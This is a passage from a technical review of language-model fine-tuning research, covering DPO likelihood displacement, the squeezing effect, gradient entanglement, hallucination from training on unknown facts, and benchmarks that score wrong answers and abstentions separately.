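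Deng and colleagues also tried DPO on the mixed pairs without SFT first. The averages were 34.5% at 7B and 44.1% at 14B, lower than with both stages, and they conclude that SFT provides a stable starting point. But the 7B average is three points higher than the same model scored after SFT alone on the full mixture. The paper gives no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether SFT on the mixture made the 7B model worse or only taught it less than the other datasets did.

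None of these tests counted hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether the answers were correct, so an arithmetic slip, an unfinished solution and an answer to a different question all lowered accuracy equally. The benchmark problems also have no reversed counterparts, so their scores cannot measure the specific error that y− represents. The obvious check would have been to ask the models the probe questions and count how often they wrote the paired answer, but Deng and colleagues report no such count.

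The paper acknowledges a related weakness in its DPO pairs. They treat one direction as always right for a question and the other as always wrong, although the two may offer complementary insights. Someone looking for the quadruple might reasonably start by working out which exponents fit together, as the reverse solution does, so a model that assigns high likelihood to such steps after the forward question is not necessarily hallucinating.

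### Later experiments on mixed directions

*DGPO* (2026) repeats the comparison with new data and turns the margin into a training objective. It starts from 817 problems in LIMO, another small curated dataset. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reversed problems, Qwen3-32B wrote three solutions to each original and reversed problem, and a smaller Qwen model checked them. The main test model was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which averaged 22.0% on five benchmarks before fine-tuning. SFT raised this to 24.2% with forward data, 25.2% with reverse data and 24.1% with an equal mixture. Tripling the reverse data in the mixture lowered the average to 23.1%.

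The ranking matches what Deng and colleagues found at 3B and 7B, but the differences are small. Three separately built sets of reverse data gave averages between 24.5% and 25.3%, a wider spread than the 0.1-point gap between forward data and the equal mixture, so the ranking only weakly supports interference. The three reverse sets also lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a version of the model already trained with reinforcement learning, from 27.5% to between 20.4% and 22.6%. Those sets contained only one direction, so a model can lose accuracy on reversed problems without any conflict between directions in its fine-tuning data.

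The training method in *DGPO* compares groups of responses. For each question, it raises the length-normalized likelihood of the three solutions to that question relative to the three solutions to its reverse. A small added network estimates whether a solution belongs to the question, and training weights each solution according to that estimate. The method raised the average accuracy of the model trained on the tripled mixture from 23.1% to 25.3%. Ordinary DPO lowered it to 20.4%, although it had helped the mixed models in the earlier experiment.

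An ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, is more informative about the margin. Without the added network, the method works from likelihoods alone, and the base model's average was 21.8%, about the same as with no training. Training to widen the margin therefore did not make the model more accurate, though *DGPO* reports no margins, so it is unclear how far this version separated the two groups.

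Two caveats apply to both experiments. *DGPO* acknowledges that some of its reversed problems may not be true inverses and that some may have no well-defined answer. In one example, the forward problem is to find the mean of all three-digit palindromes, and a supposed reverse is to find the remainder when 999 is divided by 90. AIME scores can also vary greatly between runs. Three repetitions of the method on the base model averaged 6.7% on AIME 2025, with a standard deviation of 11.1 points. The 14B models are stronger and were tested on the previous year's AIME, but differences of three problems between single runs are weak evidence.

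Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, also trained on forward and backward solutions together, but marked the start of each backward solution with a direction tag. One round of SFT on all their data raised a 1.5B model's average accuracy from 64.6% to 65.9%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 82.7% to 81.7% and Qwen3-14B's from about 87% to 84.9%. The larger models got worse here, whereas in Deng and colleagues' experiment the 14B model handled the full mixture better than the 7B model did. In both larger models the loss came from AIME, while scores on the other three tests hardly changed. Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on forward solutions alone, so their results cannot separate the effect of mixing from that of further SFT on models that were already strong.

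A mixture can also be useful later in training. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a 1.5B Qwen model to do arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a list of operations on a known number. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. Either kind can be solved forward, by following the operations in order, or backward, by undoing them from the end. A model trained only on forward solutions solved nearly all problems of the first kind but only 60% to 65% of the second. A model trained only on backward solutions showed roughly the opposite pattern, and each model solved about 80% overall.

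The model trained on both strategies, assigned at random, also solved about 80%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain that it chose a strategy at random and so used the less suitable one about half the time. Reinforcement learning on harder problems then taught it to match the strategy to the problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. The forward-only and backward-only models levelled off at about 60% and 50% on those harder problems. This explanation rests on observed behavior, because a simple program identified the strategies in the models' written solutions.

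They did not measure likelihoods, but the margin between the two strategies in their mixed model was presumably small before reinforcement learning. Neither strategy was a hallucination, since each could lead to the right answer to the question asked. The model's later success depended on having learned both. In Deng and colleagues' data, the second response answers a different question, so a model that chose between the two responses at random would be wrong about half the time.

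## The objection that a margin hides where probability goes

The gap between two likelihoods can widen in several ways, and some of them make a model's answers worse. In the table below, a model starts with equal probabilities for two one-token answers, y+ and y−, and gives a third answer, z, a probability of 0.10. Each of three changes produces the same margin of 0.69 nats.

| | y+ | y− | z | All other answers | Margin |
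|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| y+ rises | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| y− falls | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Both fall and z gains | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

The DPO loss is the same in all three cases because it depends only on how much the gap has grown. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that two models can improve equally on this objective while redistributing probability in very different ways. In the last row, the model will almost always answer z, a response the margin leaves out. The probe in Deng and colleagues' DPO stage had the same limit.

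### Likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of the preferred response, y+, that can occur while the preference loss is also falling. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as y+, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The log-likelihood of preferred responses can fall substantially even as the margin grows. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, report log-likelihoods for GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) trained with DPO on HH-RLHF. The log-likelihood of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3 nats, but the summed gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6 nats because the dispreferred responses fell further, from −258.9 to −436.9. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test pairs as well as training pairs.

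Razin and colleagues isolated the effect with prompts that state an opinion and ask the model to agree or disagree in one token. They gave each model one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens and then trained it with DPO on a single prompt, repeating this for ten prompts. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained included "No" and "Never". The size of the fall is a poor measure of the damage. The largest, from 0.99 to 0.03, came when the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", and it was harmless because the probability went to other forms of "yes", such as the lowercase one.

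An invented example shows how "Yes" can gain. A model represents the text so far as a hidden vector and also has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the token vectors are (−2, 0) for "No", (−3, 1) for "Never" and (2, 0) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, −1), and half a step in that direction changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2 and +1. If their probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46. The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by one nat, as intended, but the subtraction cancelled the negative meaning that the two words share, and both lost probability to "Yes".

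For longer responses, the hidden vectors at every position also matter. Razin and colleagues combine them in the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = H+ · H− − H+ · H+

H+ is the sum of the hidden vectors at all positions in y+, and H− is the same sum for y−. The inner product of H+ and H− roughly estimates how strongly the push against y− carries over to y+, and the inner product of H+ with itself roughly estimates how strongly the push in favor of y+ acts on y+. A higher score means a more similar pair and predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of y+. If H+ is (3, 1), an H− of (4, 1) gives a score of 13 − 10 = 3, and an H− of (1, 3) gives 6 − 10 = −4.

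To test the score, they ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by CHES and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred responses lost more likelihood in groups with higher scores, and gained likelihood in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss. Their analysis also predicts displacement when the preferred response to one prompt is the dispreferred response to another. This is true of all of Deng and colleagues' mixed DPO data, where every answer is preferred after its own question and dispreferred after the paired question.

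The most serious result is that safety training made models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts. They labeled refusals as preferred over answers that complied and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to favor another very similar one. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

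These rates come from written answers, so they show that a model can become less safe as it learns to widen its margins. But most of the margins compared two refusals. A margin between a refusal and a harmful answer might have revealed the problem, so the result is a reason for caution about the choice of y− as well as about margins in general.

### The squeezing effect

Preferred responses can also lose probability through Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely response moves probability to whichever response was already most likely.

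Suppose a model gives four tokens, A to D, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and one training step lowers the probability of D. The step reverses the SFT update for D, so each token's logit changes by the learning rate times (p − e), where p is the token's probability and e is 1 for D and 0 for the rest. The learning rate is 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the effect easy to see.

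| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Change in logit | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Probability after | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

D's probability fell by only 0.008, but A's rose by 0.103. Most of that gain came from B and C, whose logits rose by less than A's. If C is the preferred token, its probability has fallen by more than a third while its margin over D has grown by 1.08 nats. The effect depends on one token starting well ahead. If all four had started at 0.25, A, B and C would each have risen to about 0.30.

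DPO also pushes y+ up, and where both responses come after the same text, the two pushes largely cancel for the other tokens. An equal push in favor of C changes the four logits by −0.70, −0.20, +0.91 and −0.01. The combined changes are 0, 0, +1 and −1, and C's probability rises to 0.21. The squeezing effect therefore cannot by itself explain the single-token results, in which both responses come after the same prompt. Those results depend on similar tokens having similar vectors, so that their logits do not move independently.

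The cancellation fails in long responses because the tokens of y+ and y− soon follow different text. If y+ begins "I think" and y− begins "I don't", the second words both follow "I", so the pushes on them still pair up. But the push against the token after "I don't" has no matching upward push at the same point, and the same is true of every later token in a response of several hundred tokens. While upward pushes tend to spread over the different continuations that different examples favor, downward pushes reinforce one another across examples because each favors the token that is already most likely. They also concentrate probability more strongly as y− becomes less likely, although DPO gives less weight to pairs with a large reward margin.

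To find out where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland ran ten epochs of SFT followed by DPO. They took the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response, y+, and tracked the likelihood of the resulting sequence. It rose throughout DPO, while the likelihoods of most other responses in their probe set fell, including that of y+. The sequence may not be a sentence the model would write, but its likelihood is a third measurement that the margin between preferred and dispreferred responses leaves out.

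They also tried training on both y+ and y− during SFT, so that y− would be less unlikely when DPO began. This weakened the squeezing effect, and chatbot judges preferred the resulting model's answers after DPO. In this case, the higher likelihood of y− at the end of SFT was a deliberate part of a successful method.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a more general account. Let g+ be the gradient of the log-likelihood of y+, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let g− be the same for y−. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g+ − g−, so

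change in log p(y+ | x) ≈ C × (g+ · g+ − g+ · g−)

change in log p(y− | x) ≈ C × (g+ · g− − g− · g−)

C is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, β and the current reward margin. The gap changes by C times the squared length of g+ − g−, so it never shrinks. But the overlap g+ · g− appears in both lines, so neither likelihood moves independently. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The gap grows by the same amount in each of the invented cases below.

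| g+ · g+ | g− · g− | g+ · g− | Change in y+ | Change in y− | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 C | −1.5 C | +3 C |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 C | −4 C | +3 C |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 C | +1 C | +3 C |

Both undesirable patterns appeared when Yuan and colleagues trained two models on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. On evaluation data, the log-likelihoods of the preferred and dispreferred summaries both tended to rise in Mistral 7B and fall in Llama-3 8B, while the margin grew in each model. The Mistral result is especially worrying when the aim is to stop a model from giving the dispreferred response.

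The gradients of the preferred response (y+) and the dispreferred response (y−) overlap more when the responses share wording. One experiment trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages, with the correct label as y+ and the opposite label as y−. When each response was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative", y+ became more likely. When both responses continued with the same words after the label, y+ became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The two gradients conflicted at the label but were closely aligned at the identical words.

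The theory does not fit the results perfectly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula did not predict a fall in the probability of y+ for the responses with shared endings, and suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. Their proof that a single preferred token should gain probability assumes that only the model's last layer learns. Razin and colleagues allow the hidden vectors to change as well, and in their experiments single preferred tokens lost probability in every run.

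Longer training won't necessarily correct the problem. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking DPO* that the DPO loss can approach its minimum if the probability of y− goes to zero, however low the probability of y+ is, as long as it isn't zero. When they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the combined probability of y+ and y− fell, so probability must have moved to responses outside the pair.

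Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They show that the DPO loss can also be derived from an optimization problem that penalizes departures from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every optimal solution lowers both y+ and y− to at most 1/e (about 37%) of their reference probabilities.

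### Why a falling likelihood can be harmless

Displacement is not always a fault. DPO has often improved how well models follow instructions, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is frequently benign in such training. A fall in a preferred response's likelihood can even be correct. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises a response's likelihood when the response wins comparisons more often than the current model implies, so a preferred response that wins less often than the model implies should lose probability.

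There is also a statistical reason to expect a fall. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes an argument based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. If the preferred responses are typical samples from the reference model, their average log-likelihood can only fall as the model moves away from it. For example, if the reference model gives each of two equally good answers a probability of 0.5, their average log-likelihood is −0.693. If training changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the average over the same answers falls to −0.714, although the model still gives only good answers.

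The simplest reply to the objection is to record both likelihoods as well as the margin. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) do this for models that describe images in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*. They track the log-probabilities of good and bad responses on held-out data, which takes little compute, to help decide when to stop training. The two likelihoods are enough to distinguish the three cases in the opening table, and Deng and colleagues reported both. However, if both likelihoods fall, that shows only that displacement has happened. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell almost to zero, although the meaning of the likely answers hardly changed. Distinguishing that case from the one with "No" and "Never" requires checking which answers gained probability.

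### Remedies that anchor the preferred response

Several newer training methods add a term to the loss that keeps the likelihood of y+ from falling. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) combine three terms: one raises the likelihood of y+, one penalizes very low probabilities for the tokens of y−, and one widens the likelihood gap between y+ and y− until it reaches a fixed size. They compared the method with DPO on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to chat questions out of 10.

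| Model | SFT | DPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.56 | 4.92 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.93 |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.71 | 5.15 | 6.15 |

Without the term for y+, the Gemma score fell from 6.15 to 5.21, close to the DPO score. Removing the protection for the tokens of y− lowered it less, to 5.74. SLIME's advantage was less consistent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, where Llama scored 11.1 with DPO and 9.7 with SLIME. Afanasyev and Iov also tested SimPO, whose loss depends only on the per-token gap. Gemma's Arena-Hard score fell from 7.6 after SFT to 0.7 after SimPO. They attribute this drop to the model unlearning good responses, but they compared benchmark scores rather than likelihoods, so the explanation remains untested.

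Cho and colleagues instead limit the push against y− by replacing the model's probability for y− in the loss with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. They prove that, for a single pair and a loss that falls at every step, y+ keeps at least a fixed share of its original probability, which is half for an equal mixture. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the method scored 27.2 against 25.3 for DPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 74.3 against 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single run. For models that handle images, *ACPO* (2026) likewise keeps the reward of y+ fairly steady, so most of the change falls on y−.

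Another approach is to use a different loss for pairs that are hard to tell apart. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define the margin as the difference between the two responses' quality ratings, not their likelihoods. They train on y+ alone when this difference is below 0.5 and use DPO for the other pairs. With Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.37% with DPO to 14.42%, but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard from 20.4% to 16.6%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 reduced the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 3.80%.

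*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) defines small margins by likelihood, but calls such pairs noisy and uses them differently in training. It treats a small margin as a reason to handle the pair carefully and does not take it to imply that the model hallucinates.

### What applies to supervised fine-tuning

Only part of the objection applies to SFT, because SFT never pushes y− down directly. The arithmetic in the opening table holds for any training method, since Δ always leaves out the probability of a third response. But the SFT loss is the negative log-likelihood of the targets, so it cannot fall while the targets become less likely on average. During SFT, y+ can therefore become less likely only if it is outside the training data, or if other targets gain more than it loses.

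The squeezing effect runs in reverse. If the model in the four-token example trains on C, with the same learning rate of 1, C rises from 0.09 to 0.30 and A falls from 0.70 to 0.47. B rises slightly, and D rises from 0.010 to 0.013, because their logits fall by less than A's. If D is y−, its log-likelihood increases by 0.28 nats even though the margin grows by 0.92. So an unlikely bad answer can gain probability in SFT because the previously most likely answer loses so much.

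Entanglement remains, but its direction changes. Without the push against y−, Yuan and colleagues' formula reduces to

change in log p(y+ | x) ≈ η × (g+ · g+)

change in log p(y− | x) ≈ η × (g+ · g−)

where η is the learning rate. A positive overlap now raises both likelihoods. If g+ · g+ is 4 and the overlap is 3.6, y− gains 90% as much as y+, and the gap hardly grows. Shared wording increases the overlap here just as it does in DPO. The forward and reverse solutions in Deng and colleagues' data repeat many of the same numbers and steps, so a narrow margin after SFT could come from this shared text even if the model knows which answer belongs to the question.

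## The view that hallucination must be counted in what a model writes

Shared wording matters less when researchers check the answers a model writes. They don't have to choose a bad response in advance, and any wrong answer counts, including those outside the pair that a margin compares. Another argument for this view is practical. Users read a model's answers, so a shift in its probabilities harms nobody until it changes an answer.

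The best evidence for the approach comes from two studies that fine-tuned models on mixtures of known and unknown facts. Both first determined which questions the model could already answer.

### Sorting facts by how reliably a model answers them

Gekhman and colleagues call their sorting method SLiCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. Each of its ten prompts puts a different set of four worked examples before the question. The model produces the top answer to a prompt, called the greedy answer, by taking the most likely token at every step. The 16 sampled answers sometimes include less likely tokens. A fact's category depends on how often these answers are right.

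| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Right for some prompts | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

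The facts came from EntityQuestions, a set of short questions built from the database Wikidata. For PaLM 2-S, the Google model in the study, 36% of the facts were Unknown and 24% were HighlyKnown.

The label "Unknown" is based on the model's behavior, so it may cover facts that the model encodes but fails to write. Few such facts seem to have been labeled Unknown in this study, since the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly after fine-tuning on other facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried asking the model whether the correct answer was true and using the probability it gave to "true" as a score. When they used this score to label the same share of facts Unknown, the model later got many more of them right. They call the comparison preliminary, but here sampling answers identified missing knowledge better than the probability did.

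### Mixtures of known and unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues found that the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known training facts but few of the unknown ones. By 50 epochs it had learned everything in the training data. With an equal mixture of known and unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early peak to 38.8% at the end. The fall was larger for datasets with more unknown facts.

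Because every dataset was the same size, those with more unknown facts had fewer known ones, which could itself have lowered accuracy. To check, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown facts and trained on what remained. With early stopping, which ended training at peak accuracy, before the model had learned the unknown facts, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the unknown facts did clearly worse than those trained without them.

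A linear formula fits the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. In an equal mixture, U rises to 0.5 as the model learns the unknown half. This should lower the score by about 4.2 points, which matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%.

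The damage is easiest to see in models trained on a single category.

| Facts in the training data | All test facts, early stopping | All test facts, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test facts, early stopping | HighlyKnown test facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
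| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The model trained on Unknown facts lost about 40 points on questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the highest overall accuracy, higher than training on the best-known facts, because it helped the model with other MaybeKnown facts.

The harm also extended to kinds of questions absent from the training data. On seven such relations, the formula's penalty for unknown facts was 3.0 instead of 8.3. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to give answers that had no basis in what it knew. They tested only one model and noted that early stopping may work less well when a dataset combines many tasks that peak at different times.

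### How models lose facts they knew

Kaplan and colleagues recreated the experiment with open models. They kept only the two extreme categories and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on HighlyKnown facts outside the training set. A wrong answer on these facts is very likely an error the model would not have made before fine-tuning.

In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned nearly all of them. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on the known facts alone, there was no such fall, and accuracy ended at about 96%. This is strong evidence that the fall was caused by training on the unknown facts and not by fine-tuning on the question format. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B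 followed the same pattern, ending at 85% to 86% with the mixture and 95% to 97% with known facts alone.

However, the result depends on which facts are tested. On MaybeKnown facts, the mixture lowered the smaller model's accuracy from about 64% to 43%, a larger fall than on HighlyKnown facts. On WeaklyKnown facts, the mixture did less harm than training on known facts alone. Accuracy began at 15% to 17% and was still about 14% after training on the mixture, but it fell to 4% or 5% after training on known facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on well-known facts made it harder for the model to retrieve weakly known ones. Training on known facts is therefore safe only for facts the model knew well, and testing only those facts would not reveal the loss on weakly known ones.

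They also tried two ways to prevent the loss. One is to train only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and freeze the feed-forward layers, where earlier research locates much of a model's factual knowledge. The other is self-distillation. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts and save a frozen copy. Training on the full mixture then uses the loss

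L = L(SFT) + λ × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frozen copy's next-token probabilities and those of the model in training, and λ is 1. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the copy's predictions.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT on the mixture | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
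| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Standard SFT on known facts alone | none in the data | 95.8% |

Attention-only training protected old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. Versions that trained parts of the feed-forward layers fell in between, with one learning 24% of the new facts and scoring 88% on the old. Self-distillation is more useful when the new facts matter, since the model learned nearly all of them and lost only about two points from the 93% peak. Methods that restrict the weights directly did worse. The best, LoRA, which trains small added matrices, ended at 83.4%. Attention-only training may also be less dependable than it appears in the table, because in the two larger models Kaplan and colleagues had to limit training to a single attention matrix to get the same protection.

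In a further test of self-distillation on invented facts, Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty only to the copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position. Forgetting fell to about three points, as it did with the full penalty, but stayed near ten when they used 76 random tokens instead. Keeping the probabilities of plausible answers in place was enough to keep the written answers right, so those probabilities matter to forgetting, even though the study measures forgetting in the answers.

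Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely consists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. A language model picked out the examples that contained factual knowledge and turned them into test questions. AlpacaEval measured how often a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's responses to reference responses.

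| Model | AlpacaEval preference rate | Held-out facts at end of training | Change from the highest accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% | |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

The ranking matches the one in the controlled experiment, but the evidence is weaker. Only 229 test facts were HighlyKnown, so the 7.4-point fall amounts to 17 facts, and standard SFT ended just 2.6 points below its starting point. The AlpacaEval scores come from 200 instructions and vary by one or two points between runs, about as much as self-distillation's lead over standard SFT.

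### Invented place names

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the loss. The model might have learned to answer whether or not it had the relevant knowledge, as Gekhman and colleagues proposed. It might have run out of capacity, so that new facts displaced old ones. Or the new facts might have interfered with old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

They used invented places to separate these. They built the name-like places by splitting real names into tokens and recombining them, so Bergamo and Pasadena gave Bergadena. The random identifiers looked like Loc_fcfb46ee. They made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like place with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each set were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way.

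| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Forgetting after 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on held-out known facts from its peak. With a million invented facts, forgetting reached 39 points for name-like places but at most 4 for random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so the amount learned does not explain the difference. Replacing the real countries with invented ones, or with random labels, hardly changed the result.

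These figures are hard to reconcile with a shortage of model capacity, since a million facts with random names did little harm. They also count against a general habit of answering without knowledge, because every invented place was equally new to the model. Interference, which Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts, fits the figures best.

The case against the habit of guessing is weaker than the case against the shortage. A model could learn to guess about strings that look like Loc_fcfb46ee without also guessing about ordinary names. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts out of a related concern that models might treat them differently from real ones. The test also covers only questions the model could answer before, whereas a habit of guessing would show up most clearly on questions it could not answer and used to decline. Both mechanisms could be at work, and detecting the habit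 requires a test that lets the model say it doesn't know.

### Scoring wrong answers and abstentions separately

Gekhman and colleagues ran a small version of such a test. In the equal mixture of known and unknown facts, they changed the target for every unknown fact to "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the original answers. The relabelled model therefore had lower accuracy over all questions but made fewer than half as many errors. After 50 epochs, it was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, so relabelling had removed the late fall in accuracy.

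*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into training with a reinforcement learning method that gives a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Its truthfulness score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The table gives averages for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on four question sets, answered without access to documents.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
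|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no fine-tuning | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions scored as errors | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

SFT raised the share of wrong answers by 22.1 points but lowered the share of correct answers by only 7.3. The other 14.8 points came from questions on which the model had previously abstained. The test on invented place names could not detect this guessing. Measuring accuracy alone would have caught only a third of the increase in errors.

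The best-known public test of this kind is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024 with 4,326 short factual questions. A grading model marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, but people often quote only the accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that this rewards guessing. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

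Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions and corrected many of the answers. They keep the original headline score, F1, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. It simplifies to

F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

F1 still rewards a fair amount of guessing, because one more attempt raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in 2025 with an F1 of 55.6%, and at that level a guess with a 28% chance of being right raises the score on average.

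The prompt can matter as much as the formula. In August 2026 the research group Epoch AI changed how it runs the test, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Epoch AI now asks models for their best guess and tells them that errors carry no penalty. The average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI now reports plain accuracy. This version is a cleaner test of what models know, but it no longer measures whether they decline to answer when unsure.

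*AA-Omniscience*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does the opposite. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tell models to answer only if confident, and calculate

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A model that always abstains scores zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original test, where the best score was 4.8. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models scored lower on the new version, but the best net score was 54.

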